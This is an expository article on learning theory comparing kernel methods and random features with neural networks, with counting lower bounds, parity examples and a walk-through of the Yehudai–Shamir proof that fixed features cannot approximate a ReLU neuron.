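# Why Kernel Methods Fail to Learn Single Neurons and Compositional Functions That Neural Networks Learn

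## Kernels, random features and the functions to be learned

Kernel methods and neural networks both learn a function from n examples (x_i, y_i). The input x_i is a list of d numbers, and the label y_i is the value of an unknown target function f* at x_i, perhaps with noise. Both methods return a function f̂ that predicts the label of a new input. A kernel method compares the new input with each training input, using a similarity function chosen in advance, and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights inside those layers as well as the output weights.

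Kernel methods and neural networks became hard to discuss separately after Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that gradient descent on an infinitely wide network follows the same path as a kernel method with a fixed kernel. If that result described the networks people use, the established, well-understood theory of kernels would also be a theory of deep learning. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, objected that such a theory cannot explain how even a single neuron is learned.

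The usual measure of success is the squared test error, E[(f̂(x) − f*(x))²], averaged over fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Always predicting the mean of f* gives an error equal to the variance of f*, so a method whose error stays near that variance has learned almost nothing. The sample complexity of a method is the number n of labelled examples it needs to bring the test error below a chosen level. The main concern is how n grows with the dimension d. At d = 100, n = d is a hundred examples and n = d³ is a million.

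### What a kernel method can output

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a symmetric function for which the double sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative, for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²) meets this condition, as does any inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ turns an input into a list of features. Every kernel can be written as such an inner product, possibly with infinitely many features.

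Each kernel k has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space H, a space of functions that contains every finite sum f = Σ_j c_j k(·, z_j), for any points z_j, and the limits of these sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j), and for the common kernels it grows as the function gets rougher. The value of any f in H at a point x is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

Kernel ridge regression returns the function in H that minimises

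(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the price of a large norm. H can have infinitely many dimensions, yet the minimiser always lies in a subspace of at most n. To see why, split any candidate f into f_n + g, where f_n is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, x_1), …, k(·, x_n) and g is orthogonal to all of them. At a training input, g(x_i) = ⟨g, k(·, x_i)⟩ = 0, so g has no effect on the fit. It does add ‖g‖² to the penalty. The best candidate therefore has g = 0, and

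f̂(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x).

This is the representer theorem. The weights solve a linear system, α = (K + nλI)⁻¹ y, where K is the n × n matrix of similarities k(x_i, x_j) and y is the vector of labels.

The labels enter only through α. The n functions k(x_i, ·) depend on the kernel and the training inputs, and they would be the same functions if every label changed. Kernel ridge regression is thus a fixed-feature method, meaning one that fits a linear combination of features chosen without looking at the labels. The argument for g = 0 needs only a loss that depends on f through the values f(x_i), which is why Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, can treat kernel regression with any such loss in the same way. (In practice people tune γ and λ on held-out labels, which bends the definition a little. The tuning chooses from a short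 menu of fixed-feature methods, and each item on the menu remains confined to its own features.)

### Two-layer networks near their starting point

The kernels at issue in the comparison come from networks themselves. A two-layer network with N neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, max(0, z). The inner weights w_i hold d numbers per neuron, and the output weights a_i hold one. Training starts from random values a_i⁰ and w_i⁰. While the weights stay close to those values, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network:

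f(x) ≈ f⁰(x) + Σ_i (a_i − a_i⁰) σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩) + Σ_i a_i⁰ ⟨w_i − w_i⁰, x⟩ σ′(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩).

The terms with a_i − a_i⁰ describe the change in the output weights, and their features are the neurons at random initialisation, σ(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩). The random features method fits N coefficients to these features and keeps the inner weights frozen. The terms with w_i − w_i⁰ describe the change in the inner weights. Their features are the products x_j σ′(⟨w_i⁰, x⟩), one for every neuron and every coordinate, so there are Nd coefficients. Although the inner weights move, these features stay fixed because they depend only on the initial weights.

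As N grows, both sets of features average out into kernels. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work with inputs of length √d and inner weights uniform on the unit sphere, and obtain

K_RF(x, x′) = E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x′⟩)],

K_NT(x, x′) = (⟨x, x′⟩/d) · E_w[σ′(⟨w, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)].

For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 on positive numbers and 0 on negative ones, so the expectation in K_NT is the probability that a random direction w makes an acute angle with both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is θ, that probability is (π − θ)/2π, and K_NT = cos θ · (π − θ)/2π. The kernel depends only on this angle, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. It therefore favours no direction in the input space, whatever the labels are.

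The neural tangent kernel (NTK) combines the part for the output weights with the part for the inner weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth is deterministic at initialisation and stays constant during training. The wider the network, the less each neuron's activation changes during training, but the combined changes still move the output far enough to fit the data. This is commonly called lazy training.

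Width alone does not make training lazy. Misiakiewicz and Montanari stress that the factor in front of the sum over neurons also matters. With 1/√N the expansion above becomes accurate, while with 1/N the network has a different infinite-width limit, in which the weights move a non-negligible distance. Feature learning is this second kind of training, where the inner weights move enough to change the features the network computes. The exact boundary between lazy training and feature learning is debatable. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, say the NTK captures only weak feature learning, since it is accurate only for small changes of the weights. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define meaningful features for lazy networks too, and that these evolve during training. The theorems do not depend on how features are defined, because with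 a fixed kernel the predictor lies in the span of n functions that do not depend on the labels.

### Two families of target

A single-neuron target has the form f*(x) = σ(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*), with a known σ and an unknown direction w* and bias b*. Here is one in d = 100 variables, with all weights equal to 1/10 and no bias:

f*(x) = max(0, (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_100)/10).

The learner has to find a hundred numbers. A target of the form g(⟨w*, x⟩), where g can be any function, is called a single-index target. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call these targets ridge functions, but the name is unrelated to ridge regression.

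Papers differ in the length they assume for w*, which affects what their theorems mean. Ghorbani and colleagues take a weight vector of length 1 and no bias, while Yehudai and Shamir take length d² and allow a bias. Multiplying w* and b* by c > 0 multiplies a ReLU neuron by c and every squared error by c². At d = 100, a squared error of 1/50 on a neuron of length d² therefore corresponds to an error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the same neuron rescaled to length 1.

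A compositional target applies one simple function to the output of another. Take

p(x) = (x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 + … + x_99 x_100)/√50 and f*(x) = p(x)².

When expanded, f* is a degree-4 polynomial with 1,275 monomials. It can also be written as a quadratic p followed by a squaring, so a learner that found p would have only a one-variable problem left. More generally, Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that composing functions from H, the space associated with random ReLU features, gives functions that are substantially harder to approximate from within H. ReLU networks with more layers approximate these functions efficiently.

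### Counting polynomials

Most of the theorems assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors or uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The two assumptions nearly coincide when d is large, because the length of a Gaussian vector concentrates around √d. In both cases the projection of x on a unit vector w behaves like a standard normal variable z. Neither distribution has a preferred direction, so the inputs alone give no information about w*. Real inputs are usually more informative, which limits how far the theorems apply.

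Hermite polynomials are the natural coordinates for functions of z. The first few are He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z and He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. They are orthogonal, in that E[He_j(z) He_k(z)] is 0 for j ≠ k and k! for j = k. Any function g with finite E[g(z)²] therefore splits by degree:

g(z) = Σ_k (μ_k/k!) He_k(z), with μ_k = E[g(z) He_k(z)] and E[g(z)²] = Σ_k μ_k²/k!.

The ReLU, for example, has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. Degree 1 accounts for 73 per cent of that, degree 2 for 23 per cent and degree 4 for 2 per cent. The even degrees from 6 upwards share the remaining 1.4 per cent, and the odd degrees above 1 contribute nothing, because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is even. So a ReLU neuron with a short weight vector is mostly a low-degree function, with small contributions from infinitely many higher degrees. How hard it is to learn depends a good deal on whether the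 required accuracy is high enough that those contributions matter.

The degree-ℓ part of a function of d variables is its projection onto the degree-ℓ polynomials that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. On Gaussian inputs, the products He_a(x_1) He_b(x_2) … whose degrees add up to ℓ form a basis for these polynomials. When d is large, most of these products involve ℓ different coordinates, which can be chosen in about d^ℓ/ℓ! ways. The sphere has slightly fewer independent polynomials because ‖x‖² is constant on it. Ghorbani and colleagues give the exact number as ((2ℓ + d − 2)/ℓ) times the binomial coefficient "ℓ + d − 3 choose ℓ − 1". For d = 100 the counts are as follows.

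| Degree ℓ | Estimate 100^ℓ/ℓ! | Gaussian inputs | Inputs on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 166,667 | 171,700 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 4,166,667 | 4,421,275 | 4,416,225 |

Ghorbani and colleagues describe typical modern problems as having 100 or more variables (d) and between 10⁴ and 10⁸ examples (n). A data set with 100 variables and 10,000 examples has about twice as many examples as there are independent quadratics in those variables, but only about one-seventeenth as many as there are independent cubics.

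Each function He_ℓ(⟨w, x⟩) has only d parameters, but together the functions for all directions w span the whole space of degree ℓ. With d = 100 and ℓ = 4, that space has 4.4 million dimensions. A counting argument then gives a lower bound on the number of samples that any fixed set of features needs. In the compositional example, the degree-4 part of p(x)² accounts for 96 per cent of its variance on Gaussian inputs, but the inner function p belongs to a space of only 5,050 dimensions.

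### Representation, samples and computation

To say that a method can learn f* is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own proof.

A method can represent a target f* if its function class contains a function close to f*. A network with one neuron represents a single-neuron target exactly. Random features can represent it too, given enough of them. Sun and colleagues show that random ReLU features can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A claim that fixed features cannot represent a neuron therefore needs to include a limit, such as on the number of features or the size of their coefficients.

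Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the cubic target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i), in 30 and 50 variables, with a network whose inner weights all pointed along the coordinate axes, and its error was well below that of a constant prediction. They used their knowledge of the target to choose those weights, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn the target from data. They correctly present it as a bound on what a network can represent.

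A single neuron has about d unknowns, so any method needs at least some constant multiple of d examples to learn it. One method is to search a fine grid over all directions w and keep the neuron that fits best. This needs few examples, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which makes the search useless in practice.

The computational question is whether gradient descent reaches a good solution from a random start in a reasonable number of steps. For a single neuron, there are theorems that answer this. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state one showing that gradient descent succeeds with order d log d examples when the inputs are spherical and σ is bounded, strictly increasing and smooth. The ReLU is neither bounded nor smooth, so it needs a separate argument. For targets that depend on several directions, Ghorbani and colleagues point out that small networks with low error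 exist, but say they knew of no general result that gradient descent finds them.

Kernel ridge regression only requires solving one linear system, and at infinite width its function space is rich enough to approximate the target, but it may need more samples than are available. A neural network can represent a single neuron or a composition, but training may not find the right weights. A proof that networks beat kernels on some target therefore needs both a lower bound on the samples that every method in the kernel class requires and a guarantee that a specific training procedure succeeds with fewer. The lower bound and the existence of a suitable network are not enough to establish the gap.

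## The counting argument against any fixed set of features

A lower bound that covers every kernel has a short proof, even though a kernel can be almost any similarity function. Kernel regression with n examples always returns a function in an n-dimensional space, and such a space can closely approximate only a limited number of different targets.

### The projection lemma

Fix an input distribution and give functions the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)], so that ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)². (This is a different inner product from the one in the kernel's space H.) Suppose f_1, …, f_N are orthonormal: each has length 1, and any two have inner product 0. Let V be any r-dimensional space of functions, and let Πf be the projection of f onto V, the member of V closest to f. The lemma states that

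‖Πf_1‖² + … + ‖Πf_N‖² ≤ r.

To prove it, take an orthonormal basis u_1, …, u_r of V. The squared length of a projection is the sum of its squared coordinates, so ‖Πf_i‖² = Σ_k ⟨u_k, f_i⟩². Add this up over all i and swap the order of the two sums:

Σ_i ‖Πf_i‖² = Σ_k Σ_i ⟨u_k, f_i⟩².

For each k, subtracting from u_k its components along f_1, …, f_N leaves a remainder with squared length ‖u_k‖² − Σ_i ⟨u_k, f_i⟩². This cannot be negative, and ‖u_k‖² = 1, so the inner sum is at most 1. There are r values of k, so the double sum is at most r.

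Dividing by N shows that V captures, on average, at most a fraction r/N of a target's squared norm. The squared distance from f_i to the nearest member of V is 1 − ‖Πf_i‖², so the average squared error is at least 1 − r/N. For example, any plane through the origin in three-dimensional space captures, on average, two thirds of the squared length of the three coordinate unit vectors.

### What the lemma costs a kernel

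Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, applies the lemma to kernels. Here V is the span of the n functions k(x_i, ·), which contains every prediction the method can make. For an average squared error of at most ε over the N targets, the method therefore needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

V is random when the training inputs are random, but the lemma holds for every V and so also on average. The bound also holds for any rule that computes the weights α_i from the labels, so unlimited computing power and noiseless labels do not help.

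Let x have d = 30 entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be a sparse parity, the product of k = 4 unknown entries, such as x_2 x_9 x_17 x_30. There are 27,405 ways to choose the four entries. In the product of two different parities, the shared entries cancel because their squares are 1, and the product of the remaining entries has mean 0. The parities are therefore orthonormal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Any kernel needs at least 13,703 examples to explain half the variance on average over these targets. With 1,000 examples, it explains at most about 3.6 per cent.

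The labels carry enough information to do far better. A wrong parity agrees with the right one on a random input half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 25 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below 0.1 per cent. The same calculation for other values of k at d = 30 gives:

| Entries in the product, k | Parities | Examples any kernel needs for half the variance, on average | Examples that exhaustive search needs (failure below 0.1 per cent) |
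|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 435 | 218 | 19 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 2,030 | 22 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 13,703 | 25 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 71,253 | 28 |
| 6 | 593,775 | 296,888 | 30 |

The last column assumes exhaustive search rather than gradient descent, so it shows only what is possible with the given data. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network comes close.

Hsu also points out that the learner may choose its own training inputs, as long as it fixes them before seeing any labels. The input with −1 in position j and +1 everywhere else has label −1 exactly when j is one of the four positions in the parity, so thirty such inputs, one for each position, reveal the whole parity. But a kernel method trained on the same thirty inputs explains at most 0.11 per cent of the variance on average.

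Tuning the kernel's width on held-out labels loosens the bound, because the labels then determine which of M spaces is used, one for each candidate width. These spaces all lie in one space of dimension at most Mn, so with ten candidate widths the lemma guarantees only that n is at least 1,371. Tuning the ridge penalty λ does not loosen the bound, because it does not change V.

The second practice is to change the penalty, since the limit on n comes from the representer theorem, which requires the Hilbert-space norm. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) note in *Approximate is Good Enough* that penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients is much more powerful because, with one feature for each function in a finite class, it learns the class as well as any method can. The few features that receive nonzero weight then depend on the labels, so the predictor is no longer confined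 to n directions fixed beforehand. The lemma still limits the number of features, and the method has to store and search all 27,405 of them because no kernel formula avoids this.

Few natural classes are exactly orthogonal. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) contains a version of the argument for correlated targets, which uses the largest eigenvalue Λ of the N × N matrix of inner products ⟨f_i, f_j⟩. For a unit function u, the sum Σ_i ⟨u, f_i⟩² is at most Λ, so V captures at most rΛ/N on average. If every pair of targets has inner product 1/2, then Λ is (N + 1)/2 and the bound is useless. This is expected, because the average of all the targets, a single function, already captures half of each. Neurons max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) with different directions w share a mean in the same way, so a proof about them has to isolate the parts in which they differ.

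### Barron's fixed basis and Kolmogorov's width

Hsu does not know who first used the argument, but follows a lemma in a 1993 paper by the statistician Andrew Barron. Barron compared two ways of approximating functions on the cube [0, 1]^d whose Fourier transforms satisfy a smoothness condition. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, summarise the result. A two-layer network with m neurons approximates every such function with an error of order 1/√m, in any dimension. For any linear space of dimension m, chosen in advance, some function in the class has an error of at least

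(c/d) · m^(−1/d),

where c is a universal constant.

The exponent comes from counting cosine waves. There are (R + 1)^d waves cos(2π⟨k, x⟩) in which every entry of k is a whole number from 0 to R, and they are all orthogonal. The class limits how steep a function can be, so a wave with frequencies up to R must have a height of order 1/(dR) to belong to it. By the lemma, a space whose dimension m is about half the number of waves misses half their variance on average, which leaves an error of order 1/(dR). Since R is roughly m^(1/d), this error is roughly 1/(d·m^(1/d)).

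At d = 100, halving the network's error bound takes four times as many neurons, while halving the lower bound for a fixed basis takes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many basis functions. Because of the factor c/d, the inequality doesn't rule out a modest fixed basis with an error near c/100, but it does imply that improvement beyond that level is extremely slow.

Approximation theory has a name for the quantity Barron bounded. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) defines the Kolmogorov n-width of a set K of functions as the best worst-case error that one n-dimensional linear space can achieve on K:

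width_n(K) = inf over n-dimensional spaces Y of sup over f in K of inf over g in Y of ‖f − g‖.

The choice of Y can depend on the set K but not on which member of K is the target. The map from f to its approximation may be nonlinear, so lower bounds on the width hold for any method of choosing the coefficients. For N orthonormal functions, the squared width is at least 1 − n/N by the lemma.

Wu and Long (2022), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*, consider the average error over targets instead of the worst case, which gives an exact formula. The target φ(·; v) is random, with v drawn from some distribution, and the kernel E_v[φ(x; v) φ(x′; v)] has eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …. The smallest average squared error that any m fixed features can reach is λ_{m+1} + λ_{m+2} + …, and the first m eigenfunctions reach it. For N equally likely orthonormal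 targets, N eigenvalues equal 1/N, so this error is 1 − m/N, matching the lemma. If the target is a neuron with a random direction, the kernel is K_RF, the random-features kernel. Its eigenvalues therefore measure how hard neurons are to approximate with any fixed features, including features unrelated to neurons. On less regular domains, such eigenvalues and widths rarely have formulas, and *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) develops an algorithm that approximates the widths from a sample.

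### A condition that learning itself requires

Kamath and colleagues asked what a class of functions must satisfy for linear or kernel methods to learn it. Two older measures give sufficient conditions, and both require exact representation. Dimension complexity is the smallest r for which a single feature map φ into r dimensions makes every function in the class linear in φ(x). For functions with values ±1, the linear function only has to have the right sign. Margin complexity allows infinitely many features, keeps ‖φ(x)‖ at most 1, and measures how large the coefficient vectors have to be. A class is learnable if either measure is small, but it can also be learnable when both are large, because a learner can tolerate small errors and use random features, as in a randomly initialised network. Kamath and colleagues give a class of functions on d bits whose exact dimension complexity is at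 least 2^(c·d^(1/4)) for a constant c > 0, while random features in about d⁴/ε dimensions classify it with error rate ε.

The approximate dimension complexity of a function class is the smallest r for which some random feature map into r dimensions gives, for every function in the class, an expected best-fit loss of at most ε. A kernel method that reaches expected loss ε on every function in the class needs at least this many examples. To see why, suppose it does so with n examples. Drawing n inputs and using k(x_1, ·), …, k(x_n, ·) as features gives a random map into n dimensions. These features don't depend on the labels, so the same random map works for the whole class. The kernel method's predictor is a linear combination of the features, so the best fit on them is at least as good, and n is at least the approximate dimension complexity. The argument holds for any loss, and for constrained,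 penalised and minimum-norm versions of kernel learning. Conversely, for a bounded or Lipschitz loss, a number of examples proportional to the approximate dimension complexity at error ε/2, divided by ε², is enough.

Every successful linear or kernel learner needs a small approximate dimension. Kamath and colleagues did not show that every successful kernel learner also needs a small approximate margin complexity. The square of the approximate margin complexity, divided by ε², gives the number of examples that a guarantee based only on the coefficient norm requires.

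### Squared error and classification error

For squared error, Kamath and colleagues prove that if a class contains N functions of length 1 whose inner products are at most 1/(2N) in size, its approximate dimension is at least (1 − 2ε)N, where ε is the squared error. (Their formula has 4ε because they put a factor of ½ in the loss.) If the functions are orthonormal, the bound is (1 − ε)N, so a kernel method needs at least 2^29 examples, about 537 million, to explain half the variance of the parity of every subset of 30 bits. Kamath and colleagues also used their theorem to remove a limit on coefficient size from Yehudai and Shamir's result on a single ReLU neuron.

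The lemma does not rule out accurate classification, because a function can have the right sign everywhere and still fit badly in the squared sense. For example, let y(x) be ±1 and let g(x) = a(x)y(x), where a(x) is 100 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. Every sign of g is correct, yet the best multiple of g explains only about 1 per cent of the variance of y. A space that captures almost none of the parities in the squared sense might therefore still classify them well.

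The lower bound that Kamath and colleagues prove for classification error is much weaker. For the d functions h_i(x) = x_i on uniform bits, any error rate below one half requires a dimension proportional to d. A direct search needs only about log d examples, which is exponentially fewer, but d examples are still few. A super-polynomial lower bound of this kind for an explicit class would be hard to prove, because it would imply super-polynomial lower bounds on the size of two-layer threshold circuits, for which the best known bound in 2020 was of order n^1.5. For the hinge loss, the usual surrogate for classification, a lower bound on margin complexity was available, but Kamath and colleagues left the corresponding question about dimension open. This difficulty probably explains why most theorems that separate networks from kernels use squared error, even though many of the best-known successes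 of networks are in classification.

### Which target, and who chooses first

Any single target f* is easy to learn with the kernel k(x, x′) = f*(x) f*(x′). One example with f*(x_1) ≠ 0 makes V the set of multiples of f*, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty then returns f* almost exactly. So no single function is hard for every kernel. To prove that kernels fail, we must therefore fix the kernel first and then choose a target from the class.

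By the lemma, the captured fractions sum to at most n, so a kernel can capture half or more of the variance of at most 2n targets. With 1,000 examples and the 27,405 parities, at least 25,405 of them, or 93 per cent, keep an error of at least one half. Which ones depends on the kernel, so a practitioner with good reason to expect a parity of the first ten entries can build a kernel that does well on those.

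Symmetry extends the average bound to each individual parity, including x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4. Shuffling the thirty coordinates leaves the input distribution unchanged, and because it preserves every angle, it also leaves the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network unchanged. Some shuffle turns any 4-entry parity into any other, so the expected captured fraction is the same for all 27,405. Wu and Long use rotations in the same way to go from showing that some neuron is hard to learn to showing that every neuron is. For a fair comparison, the network must also use one initialisation and one training procedure for every target in the class.

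### A separation that holds under every input distribution

It also matters whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the kernel. In the parity example, the lower bound holds even if the kernel's designer knows that the bits are uniform. A kernel method that fails under one distribution also fails as a method for all distributions, so the bound applies there too. However, the proofs that networks succeed where kernels fail each assumed a particular distribution, such as Gaussian inputs. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, gave a reason to think this assumption is essential. They proved that if mini-batch gradient descent learns a parametric model under every input distribution, then with high probability a combination of polynomially many random features approximates the target.

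Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, posed this as an open problem at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. They asked whether linear models can learn every problem that gradient descent on a "benign" network can learn under every distribution. The word "benign" excludes artificial networks, such as one built to simulate Gaussian elimination, which learns all parities quickly. Ordinary networks are not thought capable of learning all parities efficiently.

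In September, Patel (2026) answered a companion question in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. The inputs are m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits each. Each function in the class has one conjunction per block, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", and outputs +1 if at least one conjunction is true. An earlier theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that the exact dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Patel showed that an algorithm can learn the class under any distribution using roughly 2^(m^(2/3)) statistical queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A statistical query returns the average of a chosen function of input and label, within a set tolerance. The algorithm uses only these averages, not individual examples, and is not a neural network.

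In October, Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network learns the same class. For every input distribution and every ε below 1/4, the expected classification error is at most ε, and the number of parameters times the number of samples is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

For any large enough time budget R, there is a class that the network learns within time R and whose dimension complexity is at least R^(c(log R)^(1/3)), which grows faster than any power of R.

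Each group of neurons reads one block of bits and their negations. The first stage of training draws a batch of examples, adds random noise to the biases, and updates each hidden weight once according to the sign of its gradient. Occasionally the noise leaves a neuron active on just a few positive examples that satisfy the block's conjunction. The update then raises the weight of every literal (a bit or its negation) that is on in any of those examples. Afterward, the neuron's input falls by one for each remaining literal that is on in a new input, and these remaining literals include every one that could violate the conjunction. Such neurons are rare, so the network has to be very wide. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and fits the output weights, which is a convex problem.

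Barzilai's theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for the network than results for one distribution do, but a weaker result against fixed features. The parity bound shows that fixed features cannot even approximate the class in squared error under uniform inputs. Barzilai bounds exact dimension complexity, the dimension a single feature map needs to give the right sign for every function on every input. Exact dimension can be exponentially larger than approximate dimension, so a moderate number of random features might still approximate the class, and the theorem does not contradict Karchmer and Malach.

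The network's design also helps, since its wiring matches the known blocks and its first stage relies on injected noise. Barzilai's next question is whether the same result holds for ordinary gradient descent without that noise. The gap also appears only at sizes far beyond practical ones. If every hidden constant is 1 and ε is ignored, m^(2/3)(ln m)² drops below m only when m passes about 24 million, which requires inputs of more than 10^22 bits.

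## The proof that random features cannot approximate a ReLU neuron

The counting argument requires many targets that barely overlap, but ReLU neurons overlap a lot. On Gaussian inputs, two neurons max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) whose weight vectors have equal length and point 60 degrees apart have a normalised inner product of 0.61. Yehudai and Shamir avoided this problem by summing many neurons to form a wave. Waves in different directions hardly overlap, so fixed features cannot approximate them, and therefore at least one of the neurons in the wave is also hard to approximate.

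### The two theorems

Both theorems assume standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and the target

f*(x) = max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩ + b*), with ‖w*‖ = d³ and |b*| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1.

(The paper's introduction gives the length as d², but the theorems have d³.) The predictor is a weighted sum u_1 f_1(x) + … + u_r f_r(x) of r features, chosen without knowledge of the target. No feature may have a root-mean-square size above exp(c_2 d). If the squared error is at most 1/50, then

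r · max_i |u_i| ≥ exp(c_3 d) / (200 d⁴).

So the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in d. The constants c_2 and c_3 are universal, and d must exceed a third constant c_1, but Yehudai and Shamir give no values for any of the three. At d = 100 the right-hand side is above 1 only if c_3 is more than about 0.24, so the theorems describe growth with d but not how many features, or how large a coefficient, any particular d requires.

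Theorem 4.1 covers features of the form f_i(Wx), where the rows of W are random unit vectors and the f_i are arbitrary functions. Neurons with random weights have this form, and so do deep networks whose first layer is random in this way. There is one bias b* such that, for every w* of length d³, the ReLU neuron with weights w* and bias b* is hard to approximate with these features, with high probability over the draw of W.

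Theorem 4.2 allows any distribution over lists of r functions, but guarantees only that some w* of length d³ is hard. It could not guarantee more, because the list might contain the target neuron itself. The lower bound on r · max|u_i| holds with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−c_3 d) over the draw of the features. (The statement of Theorem 4.1 leaves out the factor r, but the proof produces it.)

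Theorem 4.2 covers kernels because the n functions k(x_i, ·) that a kernel predictor combines do not depend on the labels. It also covers the features of the neural tangent kernel. For kernel ridge regression the coefficients have a simple bound. The eigenvalues of K + nλI are all at least nλ, so the vector α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y has length at most ‖y‖/(nλ), and therefore

n · max_i |α_i| ≤ √n · y_rms / λ,

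where y_rms is the root-mean-square label. For these targets y_rms is at most of order d⁴. Unless the penalty λ is exponentially small, n itself has to be exponential in d. The theorem gives no such bound on n for a kernel method with no penalty, whose coefficients can be arbitrarily large.

### From random directions to a wave

Yehudai and Shamir begin with a linear target ⟨w*, x⟩, where w* has length 1, and features ⟨w_i, x⟩ with random directions w_i. On Gaussian inputs the mean square of ⟨v, x⟩ is ‖v‖², so the smallest mean squared error is the squared distance from w* to the span of w_1, …, w_r. This span is a random r-dimensional subspace, and on average the projection of w* onto it has squared length r/d. When r is at most d/2, the error is at least 1/4 except with probability exp(−cd), for some constant c > 0. But d random directions span the whole space and reduce the error to zero,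 so the number of random features needed for a linear target grows only in proportion to d.

To get an exponential price they use a function that oscillates. Let a = 6d² + 1 and

ψ(z) = max(0, z + a) − 2 max(0, z + a − 2) + 2 max(0, z + a − 4) − … − 2 max(0, z − a) − 1.

Between −a and a, ψ is a triangular wave that oscillates between −1 and 1 with period 4, built from a + 1 ReLUs. If w has length d, then ⟨w, x⟩ has standard deviation d, so at d = 100, ψ(⟨w, x⟩) goes through 25 periods in one standard deviation. The ends of the wave are more than 6d standard deviations out, so inputs almost never reach them. The mean square of ψ(⟨w, x⟩) is close to 1/3, and the proof uses the lower bound 1/6.

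A sine wave with the same period shows why direction matters so much. For u and v of length d at an angle θ, the functions sin(π⟨u, x⟩/2) and sin(π⟨v, x⟩/2) have a normalised inner product of almost exactly

exp(−(π²/4) d² (1 − cos θ)) − exp(−(π²/4) d² (1 + cos θ)).

At 60 degrees and d = 10 this is below 10⁻⁵³, compared with 0.61 for the two ReLU neurons. Two waves overlap noticeably only if the angle between their directions is of order 1/d (or within that of 180 degrees), and random directions in high dimensions are almost never that close. Using a lemma from a 2018 paper by Shamir, they prove that any fixed function f satisfies

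E_w[⟨f, ψ_w⟩²] ≤ 20 ‖f‖² exp(−cd),

where ψ_w(x) = ψ(⟨w, x⟩) and w is uniform on the sphere of radius d.

With high probability, then, each feature has an inner product of at most exp(−c_3 d) with the wave. Any weighted sum g of the features satisfies

‖g − ψ_w‖² ≥ ‖ψ_w‖² − 2|⟨g, ψ_w⟩| ≥ 1/6 − 2 r max_i |u_i| exp(−c_3 d),

and the error can be small only if r · max|u_i| is exponentially large.

### From the wave back to one neuron

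Suppose the features could approximate every neuron in ψ_w with a root-mean-square error of δ, using coefficients of size at most U. Adding up these approximations, with weights of at most 2, would approximate the wave with an error of roughly 12d²δ and coefficients of roughly 12d²U. If δ is smaller than a certain constant divided by d² and rU is not exponential, this contradicts the bound for the wave. In that case, there is at least one neuron in the sum, with some bias between −a and a, that the features cannot approximate to within δ.

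This neuron has a weight vector of length d. Multiplying the neuron by d² gives the weight vector the length d³ in the theorem and replaces the error of order 1/d² with a constant. The theorem's constants are slightly off. As written, the proof gives a root-mean-square error of 1/50, which is a squared error of 1/2,500, and a bias of up to 6d⁴ + d². Making w* about seven times longer would restore the theorem's squared error of 1/50, and the exponential conclusion doesn't change.

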